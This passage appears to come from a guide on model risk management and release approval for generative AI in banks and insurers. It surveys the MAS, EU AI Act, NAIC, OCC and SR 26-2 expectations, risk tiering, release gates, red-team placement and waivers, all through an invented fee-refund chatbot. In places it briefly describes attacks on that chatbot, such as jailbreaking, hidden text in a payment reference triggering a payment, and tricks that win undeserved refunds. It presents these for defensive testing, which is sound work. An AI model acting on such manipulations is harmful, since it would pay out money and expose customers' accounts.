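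MAS has shown interest in attacks on AI, but it is less clear that it expects institutions to simulate them. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* describes a December 2024 review of practice that mentioned adversarial simulations and checks before deployment. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the dangers MAS raised in its November 2025 consultation on the guidelines included prompt injection. Neither The Business Times nor Lianhe Zaobao lists red-teaming among the final expectations, so a bank would be unwise to cite the earlier documents as proof of a current duty.

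MAS guidelines are not law, and failing to follow one is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk. The Straits Times reports that an institution remains accountable for a vendor's AI, so a bank could not blame the vendor if a vendor's chatbot gave customers false information.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a law that authorities can enforce with fines. Its most demanding duties for banks and insurers apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, and motor insurance is not on the high-risk list.

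Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, so generative AI can be included. The fee assistant would not be high-risk while it only answers questions about accounts and refunds fees. If the bank let it judge whether a customer could afford a larger overdraft, the assistant would be assessing creditworthiness and the high-risk duties would apply.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is the firm that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit score is a provider, and must take several steps before using it:

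- Risk management: the bank identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them. It repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Testing: it tests the system before release against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance.
- Conformity assessment: it checks that the system meets the Act's requirements and signs a declaration to that effect. A substantial modification later requires a new assessment.

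Setting the threshold in advance prevents a bank from lowering the standard after it sees the result. Suppose a lender decides in March that its score may reject creditworthy women at a rate no more than two percentage points above the rate for creditworthy men. If a test in April shows a gap of four points, the lender must improve the score or record why it changed the threshold. The Act does not set the threshold, so a lender could still choose a lenient one from the start.

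For credit scoring and insurance pricing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The binding law does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, whereas the PRA and OSFI, in non-binding guidance, both expect reviewers to be independent.

A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. For the credit and insurance uses on the list, it must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

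EU lawmakers linked these duties to existing financial law so that banks would not have to build two sets of controls. A bank may combine the Act's risk management with the procedures that other EU law already requires. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law also meets most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It must separately meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the high-risk duties against the banks and insurers they oversee.

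The duties for credit and insurance were originally due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A provider that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum would be €120 million.

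High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their output or performance. Where appropriate, the Act calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err and against tampering with training data. Red-teaming would be good evidence of resistance, but the Act does not require it for these systems.

The Act does require the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The testing requirement has applied since August 2025, and the delay for high-risk systems does not affect it.

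Buying such a model does not give a bank that duty, but the bank still cannot substitute the maker's results for its own. The maker looks for dangers to society at large, such as help with building weapons. It has no access to the invented bank's payment software and no reason to try to get a refund from it.

### How far European banks have got

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that fewer than 30% of surveyed European banks had integrated generative and agentic AI into their model risk management frameworks. About 29% had updated their model governance for the risks of generative AI, and another 36% were working on it.

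Progress on testing was slower. McKinsey found that 18% of the banks had validation standards for generative AI and 4% had dedicated validation tools. A quarter had created a validation team for generative and agentic systems, so some of those teams apparently had no generative AI standard to apply.

The generative AI percentages could all come from a sample of as few as 28 banks, in which case 18% would be five banks and 4% would be one. McKinsey sells advice on model risk, so it has a reason to emphasise how much work remains. The survey suggests that many European banks have no settled method for validating generative AI, but it does not show that seven in ten release it untested. A bank that keeps generative AI out of its model risk framework may test it elsewhere, for example in its cybersecurity department.

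### Insurers in the United States

American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin is a template that each state's insurance department can choose to issue, and about half of the states have done so.

The bulletin explicitly covers generative AI. Under it, an insurer should keep a written programme for AI that makes or supports decisions in regulated insurance activities such as underwriting, pricing and claims. The programme should include governance, risk controls, internal audit and oversight of vendors, and the controls should be proportionate to the potential harm to consumers. The insurer should also validate, test and retest its systems as necessary. An insurer that uses AI to summarise claim files, for example,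 might check whether the summaries leave out facts that support payment.

The NAIC bulletin does not require formal approval before launch or mention red-teaming, and it creates no new penalty for a missing test. Regulators can ask for an insurer's documents during an investigation or examination and enforce existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling. An insurer whose claims system led it to deny valid claims could break those laws even if it had followed the bulletin.

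The NAIC drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2025 to help examiners ask more consistent questions, and a group of states began piloting it in 2026. The tool is a set of questionnaires about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data they rely on. It adds no testing requirement, but an insurer that documented its tests of a high-risk system before launch will find it much easier to answer questions about that system.

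### One gate for all of them

The requirements in these places overlap enough that a single release process is practical for a bank or insurer that operates in several of them.

| Rules | Generative AI | Check before use | Red-teaming by the bank or insurer | If a firm ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | Yes, by its wide definition | Independent review and approval; temporary exceptions | Not mentioned | No stated penalty; a senior manager is accountable |
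| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | Yes, by its wide definition | Independent review and approval, scaled to risk | Not mentioned; cyber risk assessment before deployment | No stated penalty; ordinary supervision |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines (from October 2027 and October 2028) | Yes, including agents | Testing during the life cycle, scaled to risk | Earlier MAS documents discuss attacks; no clear duty | Not an offence; may affect MAS's risk assessment |
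| EU AI Act, credit scoring and life and health insurance (from December 2027) | Yes, if used for these purposes | Tests against preset thresholds; conformity assessment | Not prescribed; systems must resist attacks | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US insurers, NAIC bulletin | Yes, by name | Testing as necessary; no fixed approval step | Not mentioned | Examination; enforcement of existing insurance law |

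A single release gate would have to meet the strictest requirement at each step. The bank would first record the system's purpose, owner, version and limits in its inventory, and assign a risk tier that accounts for harm to both customers and the bank. It would write down its metrics and thresholds before testing, as the EU requires for high-risk systems. To satisfy the PRA and OSFI, a reviewer with a separate reporting line would then examine the results. Finally, a named approver would decide whether to release the system, and would record any remaining weaknesses, the controls that compensate for them and an end date for any exception.

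Red-teaming is the only part of this gate that none of these rules clearly requires of a bank or insurer. It is still worth including for systems that outsiders can manipulate, because the results would help answer OSFI's questions about cybersecurity, show whether a high-risk system resists attack as EU law requires, and supply some of the testing evidence that MAS will expect.

Applying the whole process to every tool would be wasteful. MAS accepts basic policies for tools that proofread emails, and OSFI allows exemptions for negligible risk, so a bank could approve such tools with an inventory entry and a few rules on confidential data. A credit score for EU customers would need the full process plus the Act's conformity assessment and technical documentation. If the bank adopted this common standard, the fee assistant would need independent review and a red-team exercise in any of these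 countries. It would need an EU conformity assessment only if the bank extended its role to judging who can borrow.

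## Listing the uses of AI and sorting them by risk

A bank can apply a release gate only to systems it knows about, and it lacks the resources to put all of them through the full process. It therefore starts by listing its uses of AI and giving each a risk tier, which determines how much evidence and oversight the use needs. Sorting also helps a bank prepare for examinations, since the OCC has told its examiners to tailor their reviews to the materiality of each use, according to Newsroom America.

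### An inventory of uses

SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its partners, says that an effective model inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. For generative AI, the inventory needs to list uses rather than models. A bank that recorded only what SR 26-2 covers would leave out the fee assistant. And if the same vendor model answers customers, drafts memos and summarises complaints, a single entry for "language model" would not show an approver which of those uses can pay out money.

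Each entry should therefore describe one use, with its own purpose, users and permissions. Greenberg Traurig suggests recording the owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The firm also advises banks to write down what a system may access, which actions need approval and when it must hand over to a person. The invented bank's entry might look like this:

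| Field | Entry for the fee assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of retail customer service |
| Purpose | Answer questions about fees and the customer's own account; refund fees of up to $50 |
| Forbidden uses | Advice on loans, investments or tax; any payment other than a fee refund |
| Data | Fee schedule; balance and payment history of the customer in the chat |
| Permissions | Read one account; issue a refund without approval |
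| Vendor | Supplier and version of the language model, plus any other company's model inside the product |
| Status | In development; no customer access |
| Monitoring and fallback | Daily refund totals; transfer to call-centre staff |

The status field lets the bank list a use while it is still in development. If the bank lists it only in the week of launch, validators have no time to do anything except delay the launch.

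### Finding the uses nobody listed

Some uses of AI never go through an approval process. A supplier of call-centre software might add a feature that summarises calls, and a team leader might switch it on without anyone filing a request, because the bank bought the software three years ago. Staff can also start using a public chatbot on their own, for example to shorten a customer's complaint before forwarding it.

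Asking departments whether they use AI will miss many of these cases. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, state examiners could ask an institution that reports no AI for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. A bank can check its own AI inventory against the same records. If a platform record shows that a supplier turned on "smart summaries" in March and the inventory has no such entry, someone needs to find out what the feature reads and where it sends the text. The bank can also check expense claims for chatbot subscriptions.

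BNN's *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, an accounting firm's guide, says many institutions find substantially more AI than they expected. It gives no figures, and BNN has a commercial interest in the work, but the claim is plausible because products bought for other purposes often contain AI. The guide recommends checking fraud monitoring and cybersecurity software as well as chatbots. Greenberg Traurig adds that a vendor may build its product on AI from another company that has no contract with the bank. The bank has to ask about this because the vendor may be the only one who knows.

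### Materiality under SR 26-2

The agencies' method for sorting conventional models has two parts. The first is materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output has in business decisions, and a bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgment, but the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

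The second part is inherent risk, which comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the inputs and limits in the data. Overall risk depends on inherent risk and materiality together. Suppose a bank uses the same statistical technique to predict defaults on $20 billion of mortgages and to predict how many people will visit its branches on Fridays. The two models could have similar inherent risk, but the mortgage model has higher overall risk because an error could distort the bank's lending and capital rather than just its branch staffing.

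SR 26-2 does not cover the fee assistant, but if a bank applied its method anyway, the assistant's materiality would be low. Even heavy refund losses would be tiny beside the bank's assets, and the assistant neither meets a regulatory requirement nor manages financial risk. Its inherent risk is high, because the language model is complex and the bank cannot inspect its training data, but low materiality would still reduce its priority. The bank could rank it higher by deciding that serving customers is an important purpose. Even then, the method would not directly assess whether the assistant acts without a person checking, or whether anyone can undo what it has done.

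### The OCC's seven factors and four tiers

The OCC's illustrative method for examiners does ask those questions. Steptoe lists its seven factors as decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. The factors lead to four tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce with sample uses. The table paraphrases them:

| Tier | Profile | Sample uses |
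|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | Help with underwriting; customer messages that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts |
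| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; little sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos; research help |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; people stay in full control | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

Tier 3 differs from Tier 2 in whether a person approves the system's actions or monitors them. The OCC uses the term human-in-the-loop when a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can, in practice, intervene.

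Legal 500 describes the method as scoring each use, but Greenberg Traurig reports no mandatory scoring formula, so two careful banks could put the same system in different tiers. A bank that invents its own formula should be wary of averages, because they can give nearly equal scores to systems with very different risks. Suppose the bank scores each factor from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). A simple rules-based agent that pays large invoices might score 3 on consequences, reversibility, impact and autonomy, and 1 on the rest, for an average of 2.1. An advanced drafting tool that reads confidential files might score 1 on those four factors and 3 on data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, for an average of 1.9.

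That result is hard to reconcile with the OCC's view that the simple agent could be the riskier of the two. The agent could be riskier because its mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them. If the drafting tool gets a figure wrong, an employee can catch it before anyone relies on it. But if a data error marks 5,000 unpaid invoices as due today instead of next month, the agent pays them. Permissions also matter, because a system with no access to the payment software cannot send money, whatever else goes wrong.

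The OCC was interested in this point before the framework existed. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports a speech by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, who compared AI with electronic trading. Trading software first supplied information to people, then worked alongside them and finally traded for them. Hsu warned that the consequences of weak controls increase steeply from each phase to the next, and said banks should have controls and clear accountability in place "before opening a gate" to the next one.

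Sophistication still matters, though less. A complex system has more inherent risk under SR 26-2 because it is harder to test and explain. The drafting tool's low tier also depends on staff reading the drafts. If they send its letters to customers unread, the tool has become an agent in practice, and the bank should classify it as one.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Their association, CSBS, offers examiners an optional AI Use Case Risk Tiering Worksheet. Examiners can use it to assess one application at a time and decide whether it needs a closer look, according to National Law Review. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) says the wider CSBS framework includes sample uses with risk profiles and singles out agents and third-party AI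 for extra scrutiny, and the fee assistant is both an agent and third-party AI. The worksheet helps examiners decide where to spend time, so a bank would still have to work out for itself what evidence each tier needs before release.

### Which tier the fee assistant belongs in

The seven factors point in different directions for the invented bank's assistant:

- Decision consequences: the assistant decides whether a customer gets a refund and tells her what she owes. A mistake might cost her a fee she could have avoided, but not a mortgage.
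- Reversibility: the bank can credit a customer it has overcharged. An undeserved refund is harder to recover once the customer has emptied the account.
- Customer or financial impact: each error involves a small sum, but wrong answers could reach hundreds of customers a month, and a trick that wins refunds could spread quickly.
- Autonomy: it pays refunds without approval, which is the strongest reason for a high tier.
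- Data sensitivity: it reads balances and payment histories.
- Explainability: Legal 500 describes this as whether a bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them credit. The assistant refuses nobody credit, but the bank should be able to show which fee rule justified a refund.
- Provenance: the language model comes from a vendor, so the bank depends on someone else's development and testing.

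The assistant arguably belongs in Tier 1 because it pays out money by itself, and the OCC lists "autonomous payment agent" as a sample use for that tier. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) summarises Tier 1 as uses with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances, which describes the assistant. But the fuller profile is stricter because it combines high impact with low or no reversibility, and a $50 refund meets neither condition if the bank can keep the total refunded small.

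The case for Tier 2 is based on that limit and on the nature of most of the work. The closest sample use is agent-initiated customer messages, although here the customer starts the chat. But the Tier 2 profile also assumes that a person monitors the system and can step in. The bank expects about 1,300 conversations a day, so nobody will read them all. An attacker who opened many accounts could collect 10,000 refunds, worth $500,000, overnight.

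Suppose the payment software allows one refund per customer per month and $5,000 in refunds per day, and an employee on duty can switch refunds off at any hour. An attack that went unnoticed for a weekend would cost at most $10,000. Tier 2 is the better choice for the assistant if those limits are in force; otherwise it belongs in Tier 1.

Requiring staff to approve refunds would remove most of the case for Tier 1, because the assistant would only recommend payments. The assistant still wouldn't qualify for Tier 3, because it would read account data and tell customers what they owe without anyone checking first. The bank could argue for Tier 3 only if staff also approved every reply, and even then the account data might keep the assistant in Tier 2.

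The employee also has to actually review the requests she approves. If 5% of conversations led to a refund request, she would face about 100 requests per working day, which would take five hours at three minutes each. If her manager allows half an hour, she has 18 seconds per request and will probably approve nearly everything. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a draft for insurance examiners with useful questions about whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether measures such as override rates show that the review works. If the override rate is near zero, the tool may be accurate or the reviewer may not be reading the requests. The bank could find out which by slipping 20 undeserved requests into the queue each month and counting how many she rejects.

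### What each tier would demand

Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC assigns no fixed controls to its tiers. The following scheme is purely an illustration for the invented bank and comes from no supervisor:

| Tier | Validation | Red-teaming | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full independent validation, including shutdown and recovery | In-house and outside teams attack the complete system | Executive risk committee |
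| 2 | Full independent validation of every permitted task | A team independent of the developers attacks every permission | Senior executive, with the risk department's agreement |
| 3 | A validator reviews the developers' tests and checks a sample of outputs | A short exercise if the system reads text from outsiders | Head of the business unit |
| 4 | An inventory entry and a check that the tool has no sensitive access | None | The tool's owner, under a standing policy |

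In practice, placing the fee assistant in the top tier rather than the second would add an outside red team and a committee decision. The bank would need independent validation and a red-team exercise in either tier, so a long argument over the choice would be a poor use of time.

### How sorting goes wrong

A project team can make a system look low-risk by listing its parts as separate uses. For example, a bank might list answering questions, looking up accounts and filling in refund forms separately, and each might seem safe enough for a light review. Together, they allow hidden text in a payment reference to trigger a payment, a risk that no one reviewing a single part would see. The bank should assign one risk tier to everything that a single conversation can reach.

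Names can also mislead, since teams may call a system a "tool" or an "assistant" to keep it out of the process for models. Crowell & Moring notes that the OCC's samples put general code assistance in Tier 4 but place code assistance for changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. The same product could be used for both, so the firm advises classifying by permissions and possible effect on live systems.

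A risk score can also become outdated before launch. Suppose the team scores a prototype that only answers questions, and a product manager adds refunds two weeks before launch. Nobody thinks to score it again because the language model is unchanged. Steptoe observes that new authority or access can materially alter a system's risk even when the underlying model stays the same. The bank can guard against this error by attaching the list of permissions to the score and voiding the score if the list changes.

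Even when every use is tiered accurately, the tiers may not show a risk that the uses share. If 30 Tier 3 tools rely on one vendor's model and an update makes that model worse at reading tables, all 30 may begin to misread figures in the same week. Staff won't catch the errors by comparing the tools' answers, because the answers will agree. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing this kind of aggregate risk for conventional models, but the OCC says its framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision* lists concentration among the vendor risks that state regulators highlight. As a basic check, the bank can use the inventory's vendor field to sort its uses by underlying model and see how many would fail together.

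## Where the gates sit and who may open them

Once the invented bank has placed the fee assistant in Tier 2, it knows roughly how much evidence it needs. It must still decide when to collect that evidence and who can stop the project if the evidence is poor. A single decision just before launch comes too late for some risks. By then developers may have sent customers' records to a vendor, and the marketing department may have announced a launch date.

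Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose views are not necessarily those of Wells Fargo, describe how a generative system can move through a bank's checks. Several independent teams assess the risks of a proposed use. Developers then test the system, and validators review those tests and run their own. Approval to implement the system depends partly on whether the mandatory controls exist and the monitoring plan is concrete. At deployment, staff check that the outputs are as expected and the controls are locked in place.

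### Seven gates

The scheme below follows the same order but adds gates for customer data, red-teaming and a pilot. It is an illustration for the fee assistant, and no supervisor prescribes it.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who decides | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Does the bank want this use, with these permissions? | Purpose, limits, proposed risk tier, simpler alternatives | Head of retail customer service; the risk department must agree to the tier | The team narrows the purpose or drops the idea |
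| First use of real customer data | Can the team work with real records without exposing them? | Fields needed, people with access, vendor's terms on keeping data | Privacy officer, with the security department's agreement | The team keeps using invented customers |
| End of development | Is the system ready for other people to test? | A frozen version, the developers' test results, known faults | Head of validation | Developers finish the work before validators start |
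| End of validation | Does it do its permitted tasks well enough? | Validation report with findings and limits | Head of validation, who recommends but does not release | Developers fix the faults, or the bank removes a task |
| End of red-teaming | How much damage can someone make it do? | Attacks tried, attacks that worked, retests after fixes | Head of validation; the red team can stop the launch for certain findings | Developers fix and retest, or the bank removes a permission |
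| Limited pilot | Is it safe enough for a few real customers? | Open findings, refund limits, a rehearsed shutdown | Senior executive, with the risk department's agreement | No customer uses it |
| Full release | Did the pilot match the tests? | The complete approval file, with pilot results | The same executive, with the same agreement | The pilot continues within its limits or ends |

Rejecting a proposal wastes the least work at intake, when nobody has built anything. The main question at this gate is whether the assistant should pay refunds at all. Mayer Brown gives sample contract limits for a customer service agent that may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want validators to compare a generative system with a simpler method, to see whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. The bank could make that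 comparison at intake. If a web form that applies the fee rules could handle most refunds, the language model may not need access to payments.

The customer data gate exists because harm can happen long before launch. Suppose a developer copies 5,000 real chats into the vendor's test site to see how the model handles them. If the vendor keeps the chats, refusing the launch six months later will not get them back. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's concept of data governance also covers new data created through prompts, outputs and logs, so the privacy officer should ask where those go too.

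At the end of development, the bank freezes a version, because a later change, such as a rewritten prompt, could leave the validators with test results for an outdated system. Even a frozen version can behave differently once the bank installs it for live use, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that validators check for this.

Validation and red-teaming can overlap, but a fix made for one can invalidate the results of the other. For example, if the red team finds a way to win undeserved refunds, developers might add a guardrail that blocks many messages about disputed fees. The guardrail would stop the trick but also block honest requests, so validators need to repeat the affected tests before the pilot.

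A pilot finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. If the bank offers the assistant to 5% of customers, it can expect about 2,000 conversations a month. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once in that month. The pilot will probably miss much rarer faults, as would a random sample of test conversations, and an attacker may wait for the full release.

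The pilot approver should also ask what happens if the bank has to switch the assistant off. Breeden (2025) argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that a fallback must work on an emergency timescale. If call-centre staff are to take over, the bank must have trained them and be able to call them in on demand. Breeden also expects firms to be reluctant to disconnect a faulty system they depend on. A rehearsal would help with both problems. The bank could turn the assistant off one weekday morning and measure how long customers wait.

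### Where to place the red team

A bank can put its red team inside development, under the validators, or in a separate office with the power to block a launch.

Testers inside the development team work fastest. If one of them gets the system to grant an undeserved refund on Monday, a developer can change the payment check on Tuesday and the tester can try again on Wednesday. A formal exercise late in the project might allow only two such rounds. But the product manager who promised a June launch may also decide which findings count, and a serious weakness can be deferred to the next version. After six months together, testers may also adopt the developers' view of which attacks are realistic.

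Bhattacharyya and colleagues place this work under validation and call for extensive tests against jailbreaking, which means wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions. *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of a longer paper, also treats adversarial stress tests as part of model testing. The advantage is that the same reviewer can weigh the attacks a guardrail stops against the honest customers it turns away.

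Validators may mistake attack results for ordinary error rates. If one attack in 500 wins a refund, a validator may record a failure rate of 0.2% and move on, even though an attacker can repeat the attack that worked.

A separate sign-off protects the findings when the launch date is close. An executive can overlook a paragraph on page 60 of a validation report more easily than a refusal from an office that does not report to her. However, a red team with a veto gets the blame for incidents and no credit for useful products, so it has a reason to block anything with an open finding. If executives respond by overruling it every month, the veto will soon have little effect.

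Separate signatures can also leave nobody responsible for the whole system. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, makes this argument in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It warns that when model risk, cybersecurity, data and other departments each own a part, none is accountable for the authority the bank has delegated to the whole system.

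A combination looks best for the fee assistant. Some testers work with the developers throughout, and a different team attacks the frozen version and reports to the head of validation. The bank also lists in advance a few findings that allow that team to stop the launch, such as access to another customer's account or refunds above the daily limit. The head of validation weighs all other findings. Only a senior executive outside the customer service business can lift a stop, and must give reasons in writing.

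This does not require a new department. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its partners, says that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. The statement is about conventional models, but it applies equally to red-teaming.

### Independence in practice

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and a reviewer can easily have only two of them. The engineer who built the assistant has the skill and influence to change it, but she is judging her own work. A skilled tester in the risk department may be independent, but she lacks standing if the product manager can ignore her findings. Credit-risk validators may have independence and standing but no experience attacking language models.

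Whoever pays and promotes the testers has influence over what they report. The Federal Reserve and its partners cite misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. If the customer service business sets the testers' bonuses and rewards them for launches, each serious finding costs them money. The bank can move the testers' budget and appraisals to the risk department and leave launch dates out of their targets. Paying testers per finding would create a different problem, since a tester could split one weakness into ten reports.

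The people who wrote a guardrail should test it because they know how it works, but the bank also needs someone else to test it. Suppose the developers and the red team each miss 30% of serious weaknesses. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of the weaknesses get past both, but if the red team reuses the developers' list of attacks, the figure stays near 30%.

Automated testers can have the same blind spots as the systems they test. Certavixx Technologies warns that effective challenge disappears if an AI evaluator shares models, data or dependencies with the system it evaluates, unless the bank guards against this. If the vendor's model both writes the assistant's replies and grades them, it may misread a fee table the same way both times.

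Validators can lose their independence by helping too much with development. iason recommends that they avoid becoming co-developers in practice. For example, a validator may report that the assistant confuses monthly and annual fees and explain what seems to cause the error. If she then rewrites the prompt, someone else should judge the new version.

Outside testers are worth their cost when the bank lacks the necessary skill or its own staff have reasons not to search thoroughly. If an outside exercise costs $60,000, the risk of refund losses would hardly justify the fee, because the refund limits already hold a weekend's losses to $10,000, but the risk of leaking thousands of customers' account data might. The testers also need enough time and a test copy of the payment software. With two days and only the public chat window, they will miss most of what a patient attacker could find.

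The Federal Reserve and its partners say that a bank that hires outsiders should still oversee their work and fit it into its own process. A consultant's certificate therefore cannot replace the bank's own decision.

Under SR 26-2, internal auditors assess whether the practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not repeat development or validation. For example, an auditor could pick ten releases and check whether the live version matches the tested one, whether the right person signed and whether the business met the conditions. Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's view that some consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or substantive audits.

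The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes separate OCC guidelines for large banks that specify the roles of the three lines and give the board an active part in oversight. The OCC has proposed limiting the guidelines to about eight of the largest and most complex banks, while keeping the power to apply them to others with heightened risk. With $80 billion in assets, the invented bank would probably fall outside that group if the OCC adopts the change, but it would still need people who can say no to the customer service business.

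### The approval file

The approver should be able to see what the bank is releasing, what could go wrong and who disagrees. Steptoe suggest that the records a bank shows examiners could include risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions and override procedures. For the fee assistant, a complete file could contain:

- the approved purpose, the permissions and the reasons for the risk tier
- the exact version of the language model, prompt, guardrails and payment rules
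- the validation report, including the tasks on which the assistant did badly
- the red-team report, with every successful attack and the result of each retest
- each unresolved finding, with an owner and a deadline
- the refund limits, the monitoring thresholds and the results of the shutdown rehearsal
- any written objection from a validator or red-teamer
- the decision, its conditions, the date and the names of those who made it

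The evidence sent to the executive who signs a release should begin with a two-page summary, with the worst unresolved finding at the top. She cannot judge the evidence if she receives 300 pages at five in the evening and must sign by nine the next morning. Crowell & Moring warns against reducing human review of AI to "a nominal click", which also applies to executives who sign releases.

### Four possible decisions

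The approver can choose one of four outcomes:

- Release: the assistant goes live as the file describes it, and the executive accepts the residual risk.
- Release with conditions: it goes live with a restriction that someone can check. "Improve monitoring" is too vague, but "refunds stay off until the red team has repeated its failed test" is clear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give another example, in which validators restrict a model that produces too much offensive language if it has no suitable filter.
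- Return: the approver names the fault and the evidence she needs to see next time. The team keeps its place in the process and repeats only the affected tests.
- Refuse: the bank will not use the system for this purpose in this form. The team must go back to intake if it wants to try a different design.

A bank that avoids outright refusals may return the same weak proposal repeatedly until someone gives in and approves it. The bank should make clear that silence never counts as approval. If the risk department has not replied by the launch date, the launch waits or the executive asks for a waiver.

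### Waivers

A waiver lets a system pass a gate without some of the required evidence. The agencies allow urgent use of conventional models before validation is complete, and Britain's PRA expects exceptions for material models to be temporary. A bank can apply the same approach to generative systems.

Suppose a storm closes the bank's main call centre while the assistant is still in validation, and the head of customer service asks to launch the assistant early. She should not grant her own request, because her department gains from the launch. A reasonable rule would let only an executive at least as senior as the usual approver grant a waiver, and only if the risk department agrees. If the executive and the risk department cannot agree, the chief risk officer would decide.

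The waiver should also limit the damage from any flaw that the missing evidence might have revealed. In this case, the assistant could spend 14 days answering questions about fees from a fixed list, with refunds and account access switched off. If the call centre is still closed after that, the executive must decide again, using what the bank has learned. The software should enforce the deadline by switching the assistant off unless someone renews the waiver.

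The bank needs one register of waivers. The Federal Reserve and its partners say good documentation can help a bank track exceptions, and Morrison Foerster says internal reports on AI may include exceptions to controls. The number of waivers that have expired while their systems keep running is more informative than the total, which may grow simply because the bank launches more systems.

Suppose the invented bank has 12 waivers on its register in January, one of which has expired. In June it has 20, with five expired, and by December it has 24, with 15 expired. The total has doubled, but the expired share has risen from 8% to 63%. By then, project teams have learned that they can ignore a deadline without losing their system, so the gate no longer constrains them. Repeated renewals can hide the same problem, so the register should show the original expiry date as well as the latest one.

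### Does validation hold up harmless tools?

Business teams complain that fully validating every tool delays useful work without making customers safer, and they may be right. If 60 new uses of AI reach the bank's validators each quarter and they can fully validate only 15, 180 will be waiting after a year. The fee assistant may be queued behind a tool that tidies meeting notes, while staff tired of waiting paste their notes into a public chatbot.

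Tiering removes much of this queue. iason recommend that the tier directly determine the depth of validation. The bank can also pre-approve patterns, which are designs that validators examine once and teams then reuse within fixed limits. One pattern might cover tools that use an approved vendor model to summarise internal documents, handle no customer data, cannot take actions and have an employee read each summary. A team whose tool fits the pattern adds it to the inventory and starts work. If 48 of the 60 uses fit a pattern, 12 remain, which is within the validators' capacity.

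The reply is convincing for low-risk tools if the bank checks that they stay within their pattern. A team may describe its tool in a way that makes it seem to fit the pattern, or connect it to customer records three months later. Validators could inspect one in ten of these tools each quarter and stop teams that break the pattern's limits from using it. The bank would also need to re-examine the pattern when the vendor releases a new version of its model.

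Patterns don't help the fee assistant, and delaying its release can also hurt customers. Breeden argues that a language model should be judged by whether it does as well as people in similar roles. If call-centre staff misquote fees in 3% of conversations and the assistant does so in 2%, each month of delay means about 400 extra wrong answers across 40,000 conversations. He also considers validation before deployment insufficient for language models, because they generate new content and can respond unexpectedly. He would make continuous monitoring the main control.

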